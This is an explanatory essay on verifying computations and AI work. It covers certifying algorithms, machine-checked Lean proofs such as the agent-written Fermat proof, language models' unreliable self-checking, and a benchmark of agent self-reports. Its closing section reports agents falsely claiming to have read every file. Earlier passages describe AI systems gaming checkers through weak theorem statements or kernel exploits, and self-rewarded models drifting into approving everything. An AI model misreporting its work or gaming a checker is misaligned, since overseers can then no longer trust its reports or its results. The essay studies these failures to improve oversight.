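The same rule can repair a program that is only occasionally wrong. Suppose *P* errs on 1% of inputs and someone needs the value at *x*, which may be one of them. She picks *r* at random and adds *P*(*r*) to *P*(*x* − *r*). Each of these inputs, taken alone, is completely random, so the sum is right at least 98% of the time, even if *P*(*x*) is always wrong. The majority of five such sums is wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts. Choosing a new random *r* for each sum makes the errors independent, as the jury theorem requires. Kohli's panel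 of AI judges fell far short of what the theorem predicts because the judges made the same mistakes.

These results usually assume that *P*'s answer depends only on its current input. A program that stored earlier questions and adapted its answers to them could defeat some of the tests, including the additivity test.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

A program can make checking even easier by returning evidence along with its answer. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed such programs in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011) and called this evidence a witness.

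Suppose a host asks a program whether guests can be seated at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. This is the same as colouring the points of a network with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. If the answer is yes, the program returns a colouring, and the checker looks at each line once. If the answer is no, the program returns a closed loop of quarrels with an odd number of people in it. People around the loop would have to alternate between tables, but because their number is odd, the last person would share a table with the first, with whom they have also quarrelled. The checker only has to confirm that the quarrels in the loop are real and count them.

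Every network has either a two-colouring or an odd loop, but never both, so a correct checker never accepts a wrong answer. It also needs no randomness. An early version of Mehlhorn and Näher's software for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly answered no for some networks. Users couldn't check the answer because it came without a witness, and any witness for a wrong answer would have had a visible defect.

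Some true answers have no short proof that a program can easily supply. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route is 400 kilometres long by adding up the distances, but confirming that no shorter route exists is usually far harder.

### Proofs for a small program to read

A proof is a witness for a theorem, but proofs written for people take a lot of work to check. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. As Anthropic recounts, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians spent two months on it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to work around it.

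A proof assistant such as Lean makes the checking mechanical. The author writes every definition, statement and proof in a formal notation. Helper programs called tactics fill in routine steps, and a comparatively small program called the kernel then checks the fully detailed proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Even if the author is guessing or a tactic has a bug, the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow.

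In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took them 11 days to write and is about 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, but the reviews were fallible. On the last morning, one agent reported that it had passed a false lemma because it had argued about a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. In Lean, an error like this mostly wastes time. If every reviewing agent had missed it, the team would have kept trying to prove something false, and Lean's kernel would have rejected each attempt.

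The platform coordinating the work marked the theorem as proved after compiling each piece separately, assuming the statements that piece relied on. One agent told colleagues that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project, which would have failed if the result relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, a separate kernel that outsiders had written in another programming language, also checked the whole proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the proof and told Anthropic that it makes "no assumptions other than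 the axioms of mathematics".

A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. That is a lot of computation, but it is less than writing the proof took, which was about six billion tokens of model output, and it requires no mathematical judgment.

The checking works just as well when many more agents write the proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. Their proof was one-seventh as long. The help they received included a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. An automatic grader checked each submission, so nobody had to establish whether any agent was a competent mathematician.

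The largest example so far is a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of every finite group. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version, which has about 43.1 million lines. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, had to work around one published argument, for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

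Specialists had relied on that literature for decades. Human referees have the same training as the authors they review and tend to consider the same omissions harmless. A kernel checks every step, including those a specialist would consider obvious.

### The statement and what someone meant by it

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one intended. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended meaning.

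Some mistakes in the wording are more dangerous than others. If someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem forgets to require positive numbers, the statement becomes false, since 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>, and nobody will manage to prove it. A slip that makes the statement too weak is worse, because the statement becomes easier to prove and the kernel accepts the proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, one participant noticed such a slip in an attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The formal version put no condition on the region containing the fluid, so a "solution" could use an empty region. An AI system that tries many wordings until one is accepted will tend to find slips of this kind.

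As a precaution, someone other than the prover usually writes the statement first. Comparator takes a file containing the theorem without a proof and rejects any submission that changes the statement or a definition it depends on. In an earlier discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute favoured preparing these files for many open problems, but cautioned that the file itself can misstate the problem.

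Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually safe case. Its statement needs little beyond addition, powers and whole numbers, and a reader can compare it with the original in a minute. The agents' thousands of intermediate definitions could be odd without weakening the result, because none of them appears in the final statement. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. Its list includes sixteen infinite families of groups constructed over finite fields and 26 exceptional groups, and to know what the theorem states, a reader must check that Lean's definitions describe the right groups.

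The same problem arises with proofs about software, where people usually agree less about what the statement should be. A discussion posted by bumbledraven (2026), *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, concerns a program with two bugs, neither of which contradicted its proof. One commenter explains that the first bug let someone make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The second was in the software that runs Lean programs, and the proof assumed that software was correct.

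### Trusting the checker

According to Lean's website, its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". In July 2026, the developers released fixes for two bugs that could each make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first bug, which was found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and did not affect comparator. Its *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), published six days later, announced a fix for the second, which did affect comparator.

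Running several independently written kernels protects less against deliberate attacks than against honest mistakes. An honest mistake would have to get past every kernel by chance, while an attacker can search for a single proof that gets past them all. Nanoda did not have the second bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda.

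The guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This classification reflects what the checking has to withstand. It is sensible because a system under pressure to get a proof accepted may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a valid proof.

A checker's approval can also guarantee less than its users think. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense for which Lean displayed its usual check marks. The "proof" relied on a feature that accepts the results of compiled code, and the compiled code for one operation did not match Lean's own definition of it, so the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms in Lean would have seen an extra one beside the standard three.

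None of this is much reason to doubt the Fermat proof. It follows a published argument, passed checks by two kernels and uses only the standard axioms, and mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. The risk that a checker accepts an invalid proof matters more for a new result, where the check may be the main reason to believe it.

Even with every recommended precaution, users have to assume that the kernels share no exploitable bug and that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The sandbox in which comparator runs a suspect proof also depends on the operating system and the hardware, according to the tool's page on Reservoir.

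Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a checker's source code would not remove such assumptions. Computers run the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a back door to one program and built the same behavior into every new copy of itself that it compiled. The source code of both the program and the compiler could show no sign of this. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

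David A. Wheeler later developed a partial answer. His method rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source with the help of an unrelated compiler, then checks that the result is bit-for-bit identical to what the suspect compiler produces from the same source. A hidden addition shows up as a difference unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching one. As with the second kernel, we still have to trust that two separate things aren't wrong in the same way.

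### What a certificate leaves out

All these methods check claims about fixed objects that the checker has in full, such as two matrices, a network or a formal statement. Most claims about actions can't be checked this way. If an agent reports that it read all 40 files in a folder before editing any of them, or that it never opened the customer database, nobody can confirm this from the report alone. Any evidence would be in logs or the state of the machine, which someone must have preserved.

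A few actions do leave something like a certificate. An airline could digitally sign a booking, and the agent could pass on the signature but not forge it. But the signature would show only that the airline had vouched for the booking. An agent has no equivalent for most of what it does, and especially not for what it says it refrained from doing.

Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Fermat proof without trusting Anthropic or Claude. But the proof file contains nothing that would let them check that the work took 11 days or that people wrote none of the mathematics. For those claims they depend on Anthropic's records of the run, and Claude chose most of the excerpts from its reasoning that Anthropic published.

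## How well language models judge their own answers

Few of the questions people ask language models have answers that a multiplication or a Lean kernel can confirm. For the rest, the easiest check is to ask the model whether its own answer is right. Early results looked promising. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) reported significant improvements on mathematical, commonsense and logical problems when models scored their own candidate answers. Reflexion and Self-Refine, two much-cited systems from 2023, had a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite its work.

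The main reason for optimism was that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model that can't reliably find a correct answer might still recognise one.

### The answer key in the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the best-known gains from self-correction depended on the answer key. In those experiments, researchers stopped asking the model to revise once its answer matched the key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This helps a lot on multiple-choice questions, because a model that learns its first choice was wrong can try another option.

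Huang and colleagues tested whether language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.8% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its score rose to 89.7% when an answer key determined which answers to keep, but fell to 38.1% after one round of review when the model had to decide for itself. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, two rounds of review without the key lowered GPT-4's score from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4-Turbo lost only a point or two. The researchers tried three wordings of the review request, and accuracy fell with all of them.

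GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the word problems. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. The wrong options in the everyday-knowledge test usually look relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to look for problems with its answer pushes it towards one of these options.

Two other reported gains also disappeared in fairer comparisons. In one method, three copies of a model debate the answer for two rounds, producing nine responses in total. This scored 83.0% on the word problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the request for revision had contained instructions that the original request lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original request, first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the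 score to 75.1.

### Puzzles that a short program can check

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two joined points of a network may have the same colour. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then prompted in a separate query to criticise it, and this cycle repeated for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a short program checked the solutions instead.

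| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies only "right" or "wrong" | Program picks from 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

GPT-4 had all the information it needed to check a colouring of a network, but in its criticisms it cited lines that were not in the network. In a separate test on 500 colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Only 17% of the colourings it accepted were correct (5 of 30), compared with 24% of all 500, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong.

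The argument that checking is easier than solving compares the best procedure for each, so it applies to a program that looks at every line. Stechly and colleagues argue that it has little bearing on a model that mostly retrieves something resembling what it has seen before. The results in their last column also cast doubt on the value of criticism. In those runs, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer. Detailed feedback made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

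These results are dated, because GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations behind the models of late 2026 and lacked the long training in step-by-step reasoning that has since become standard. But later work has not overturned the general finding. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes published results on unaided self-correction as mixed and often negative. Outside feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison the survey lists.

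One reason may be that models often don't check in the way the argument assumes. When *S²R* (2025) asked existing models to verify answers, they tended to solve the problem again and see whether the two answers matched. The second attempt is no easier than the first and can go wrong in the same place. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) likewise concludes that on tasks with a right answer, a model's unaided revision behaves like a fresh attempt, with no overall gain or loss.

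### What a self-check adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit of a check by its verifier gain:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and solver accuracy is the share that were right before any checking. For the opening section's two checkers, the gain is about 0.28 when *f* is 0.2 and about 0.07 when *f* is 0.7. Lu and colleagues tested 144 solver-checker pairs on the problems, letting the solver try up to ten times until the checker accepted an answer. The formula predicted the actual improvements well.

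A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If a solver is right 90% of the time and a checker accepts every answer, the checker's verdicts are 90% accurate, but its gain is zero because it rejects no wrong answers.

Gains are also limited because precision cannot exceed 1. The checker with *f* = 0.2 raises precision by 0.28 when 60% of answers are right, but by only 0.08 when 90% are. A small gain for a strong solver therefore doesn't prove that the solver checks its answers badly.

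Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to social science. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when it checked answers from another model in its family, and most when it checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, though slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

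To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were. Checkers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the solver's work more closely resembled the checker's own. They advise choosing a checker that "thinks differently" from the solver.

Differences in ability may explain some of the advantage of checking other model families' answers. A strong model that checks other families mostly checks solvers weaker than itself, which leave more room for improvement and, as in the case Gupta and Joshi cite, may make mistakes that are easier to spot. A fair test of self-checking has to separate the effect of a model checking its own answer from the effect of the solver's ability.

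Lu and colleagues propose that reasoning models gain so little from a separate self-check partly because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two older families that did gain something from a separate self-check. This would also explain why *Mind the Gap* (2024), which studied older models, found that the benefit of checking grew with the amount of computation used in their initial training.

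The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases shows only that the text looks like checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most such passages have little influence on the final answer. If so, reasoning models can't have already gained the full benefit of checking while they were solving.

The type of task also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in logic and mathematics than in tests of factual knowledge. Someone who doesn't know which river runs through a city needs that same fact to check an answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared models' verdicts on their own answers with a simpler measure of confidence, the probability they had assigned to the words in those answers. For Phi-2 and several Qwen models, all small and now old, the verdicts were much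 better than the probabilities at identifying errors on school science questions. The verdicts were unreliable on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Choosing among one's own answers

A self-check can still be useful if it helps a model choose the best of several attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models attempt each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times. GPT-5.4-mini found a right answer at least once on 47 of the problems (54.7%), but when it picked its own best answer, it was right on only 36 (41.9%). Majority voting also got fewer than 47 right.

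Jain calculates that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a single answer. This implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time. The model's judgment therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, leaving it almost thirteen points below a perfect choice. That is a benefit, although the paper presents the result as a failure. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43%.

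Jain also reports that an outside checker helps only when it is at least as capable as the solver. A stronger model from another family raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With only 86 problems, those changes amount to three more correct answers and two fewer, which could easily be chance. The claim that the gap widens as models improve rests on a comparison of only two models. Both are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' systems and less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

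Language models may misjudge their own answers partly because of how the question is posed. *V₁* (2026) found that models choose better when they compare two of their answers than when they score each alone. A comparison lets the model focus on where the two solutions differ instead of judging each as a whole.

In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six smaller models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. None of them scored higher on the GSM8K word problems when asked to check its own answers. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points, while the losses for some of the larger models were small enough to be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the Gemma models scored higher, but these gains could also be due to chance.

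Even an outside checker can be almost useless on the particular mistakes a model makes. When Kim used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a much more capable model, as the checker, it accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of the Gemma models. Even if it had also accepted every right answer, a pass would have multiplied the odds of correctness by only about 1.1. Current models make few mistakes on these word problems, so the 89.5% rate may come from a small number of answers.

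### Whether models favour their own mistakes

A model might accept its own mistakes because it accepts nearly everything, because those mistakes are hard for any checker to catch, or because it is judging itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025) shows how easily these causes can be confused. It asked models to mark each step of solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. This could be self-favouritism, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's errors, so they may have been harder to see.

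*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the three explanations using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis controlled for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's mistakes were to all the models, then estimated how much more lenient models were toward their own mistakes.

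All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. Authorship multiplied the odds of acceptance by between 2.32 and 8.53. A checker that would otherwise accept half of a set of wrong answers would accept about 70% of them at the low end of this range and about 90% at the high end.

The models could not see who had written an answer, so a preference for their own work isn't needed to explain this. When Jin and colleagues hid the original wrong answers and had the models solve the same questions again, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. A model that misreads an X-ray once will probably misread it again and then judge its earlier answer to be correct.

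Results on whether models favour their own answers are more mixed in studies where shared mistakes matter less. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) examined 20 models that judged the quality of responses. Eight favoured their own responses, nine marked their own down, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own responses. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted correct repairs to their own drafts more than a fresh model would, and found little or no effect. A model can therefore tend to approve its own errors without generally preferring its own work.

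The six models Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers across five datasets. That figure shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026, because the six are small open models, mostly with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. In a related comparison, they also accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about ordinary images. When a model's verdicts guided its revisions, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong after five rounds and had the model's approval. At most 5.9% had become right.

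Having the model look at the image again did not solve this, but asking it a more specific question helped. Suppose the model's first answer places a shadow in the left lung and its second attempt places it in the right. The disagreement shows what to check, so a fresh run of the model, which sees neither answer, is asked where the shadow is. The original answer is kept only if the new report supports it. In a trial, this kind of check revoked 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. As with Blum and Kannan's hidden coin flip, the response can count against the original claim, but here it comes from the same model, with the same weakness at reading images.

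### Training a model to check itself

Almost none of the models above were trained specifically to judge their own work, but the strongest evidence for self-checking comes from studies of models that were. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and in mathematics the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. Chen and colleagues instead showed a model a problem and one of its own solutions, and rewarded it for correctly stating whether the solution was right. They used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution right would be correct only half the time.

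Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then had them judge another model's solutions. Practice at checking raised the smallest model's accuracy on this task from 45.6% to 62.3%, while the same amount of practice at solving problems raised it only to 46.0%. They conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. The evidence is weaker in the largest model, where practice at solving raised checking accuracy to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% reached through practice at checking.

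Training models to check solutions also made them better at solving problems. On six mathematics tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% after training only to judge solutions, and 38.9% after training to produce them. The version trained to judge wrote about a quarter as much text per problem as the version trained to produce solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that it recognised when it had made a mistake and spent less effort on checks that changed nothing.

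In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models derived from Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to both solve problems and check their own answers. They did this because outside scoring models had brought only marginal gains. They attribute this to a mismatch between the solver's specialised output and what a general scoring model had learned to judge. After training, the models could improve their results by checking several of their own answers. This is an exception to the advice to use a different model as the checker, since a model trained to check its own answers may judge its mistakes better than an outside model that has rarely seen similar ones.

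A right-or-wrong label doesn't show a checker where a solution fails. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that labels alone brought little improvement when a model had to revise its answers to hard problems repeatedly. A model can often find a flaw if it has a correct solution to compare against, so they gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and had it criticise an attempt. They then trained a second copy to produce similar criticism without the reference.

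Qwen3-8B's first attempts at the hardest science questions in the test were right 1.5% of the time. Revising with untrained self-checks raised this to 2.1%, and revising with the trained checker raised it to 21.0%. A related model with about 30 times as many parameters scored 8.0% without a checker. The trained checker also roughly doubled final accuracy on hard mathematics problems. With the untrained checker, the solutions' scores kept rising from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, because revision made wrong solutions more convincing.

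### Where the training gets its answers

All this training relies on someone knowing which answers or proofs are correct. Chen and colleagues used an answer key, and Wu and Raghunathan used full reference solutions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applied self-checking to proofs, which have no final number to compare. It trained one model to find faults in proofs and another to judge whether those faults were real, and rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing its own faults. According to *FABSVer* (2026), a later paper on mathematical self-checking, this training started from human annotations. The developers later labelled harder proofs automatically, using extra rounds of checking.

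In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model using its own verdicts as the reward. The model answered requests with several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, and then judged whether it had met each one. The same parameters produced the answers and the verdicts, so training could raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient. The verdicts became more lenient. The measured reward kept rising while the model's score under fixed rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

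Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. Once every answer passes, a pass is no better evidence than the answer in Reid's example. To prevent the collapse, they had to add examples with known labels and a penalty for approving everything.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, come closest to doing without outside answers. Their model, Qwen3-4B, wrote up to eight solutions to each of thousands of questions. It then judged whether each solution fitted the question, had its facts right and reached a correct conclusion. In the strictest version, it made each of these judgments five times and kept only solutions that passed all 15. The researchers then trained the model on the solutions it had kept.

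The trained model scored 10.0 points higher on one set of competition mathematics problems and 6.7 points higher on another. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points appears to be the sum of the two. The paper also reports combined gains of 11.1 points on two science tests and 8.3 points on two coding tests. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding, so filtering them with self-checks helped.

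This does not contradict the collapse that Dash and colleagues observed. Lee and Liang used the model's verdicts to select training material but never rewarded it for approving solutions, so nothing pushed it towards leniency. Their filter can be unreliable and still improve the training material, as long as it accepts a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones. The researchers did, however, use tests with known answers to decide which saved version of the model to keep.

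Self-checking also requires some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* took 51 competition problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each, and used a test set in advance to see whether the model was better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it. The model failed on every criterion. A larger model might do better, but there must be some level of difficulty at which it too can't tell valid reasoning from invalid.

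### Tasks without an answer key

Self-checking would be most valuable where no answer key exists, and the training studies offer the least evidence about that case. Chen and colleagues' models learned to judge another model's solutions as well as their own. But the researchers trained and tested them in mathematics and leave open whether the benefits would extend to planning or images. Wu and Raghunathan also succeeded in science, but they applied the whole method again to science questions with reference solutions, so their result does not settle the question.

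Researchers could test whether self-checking transfers between subjects by training a model to check mathematics and then comparing its judgments in law or medicine with answers it has never seen. Until such tests succeed, it seems safer to assume that the training works only in areas where people could supply the answers. Most of these studies also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might transfer the skill better, though in Lu and colleagues' results they were not reliably less likely to accept their own wrong answers.

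There is more evidence on how well the strongest models of late 2026 write checks than on how well they judge their own answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. GPT-6-astra came first, with 62.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the correct verdicts, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 54.0 and Kimi K3 with 53.4.

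The programs' main fault was that they were too strict. Depending on the model, they rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid work but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid work. On one group of tasks, the programs by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the deliberate attempts to fool them but also rejected 77% of the valid solutions. An agent that had to satisfy such a program would often have to redo correct work.

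## How accurately agents report what they did

An agent that misreports its own work usually has access to the relevant facts, whereas a model that answers a question wrongly may lack them. For example, an agent that reports reading a file can normally check whether its transcript contains the call that opened the file when it writes the report.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* distinguishes overclaims from hallucinations by the evidence needed to identify them. A reviewer can identify an overclaim from the log of tool calls alone, but has to compare a suspected hallucination with a source or with the world.

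### OverclaimBench

That study's benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. In the fourth, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the fifth, it plans a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The smallest collections have 100 files.

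All the tasks are feasible, and the prompts ask agents to explain how they scoped their reviews. Each collection fits in the context window of every one of the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

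A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search that returned one such line was enough, but a list of file names was not. When an agent missed any files, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared its report with the list of untouched files and classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or explicitly claimed a full review.

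Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those (52.8%) they explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 213 they did not mention the gap. The study classifies both kinds of report as misleading, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report.

| Model | Runs | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
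|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
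| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an outright false claim, but it did not mention the gap in more than half of its runs. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it.

Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't disclose that it had opened only 136. In another run, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The agents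 in the other runs could also have disclosed what they hadn't read without doing any more work.

### Defects in the unread files

Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Before running any agents, the researchers recorded every line a reader would need to see to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it did not report the defect after they repaired it.

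Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when their tools had returned all the necessary lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

The false claim itself doesn't make an agent miss anything. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete. The comparison group also includes some shallow reviews. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so an agent can truthfully say it opened every file and still have missed much of the material.

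### Handing the reading to other agents

Some agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the work. In a separate experiment, the researchers required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents in 600 runs and forbade them from doing so in another 600.

Subagents made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews with subagents were misleading, compared with 80.7% of those without.

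The study concludes that delegation does not improve honesty, which is fair for the incomplete reviews. But someone receiving a report would also care how often any report misleads. By the study's counts, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 in 600 runs with delegation, because fewer reviews were incomplete. Reports admitting that a review was incomplete fell by a much larger proportion, from 66 to 12.

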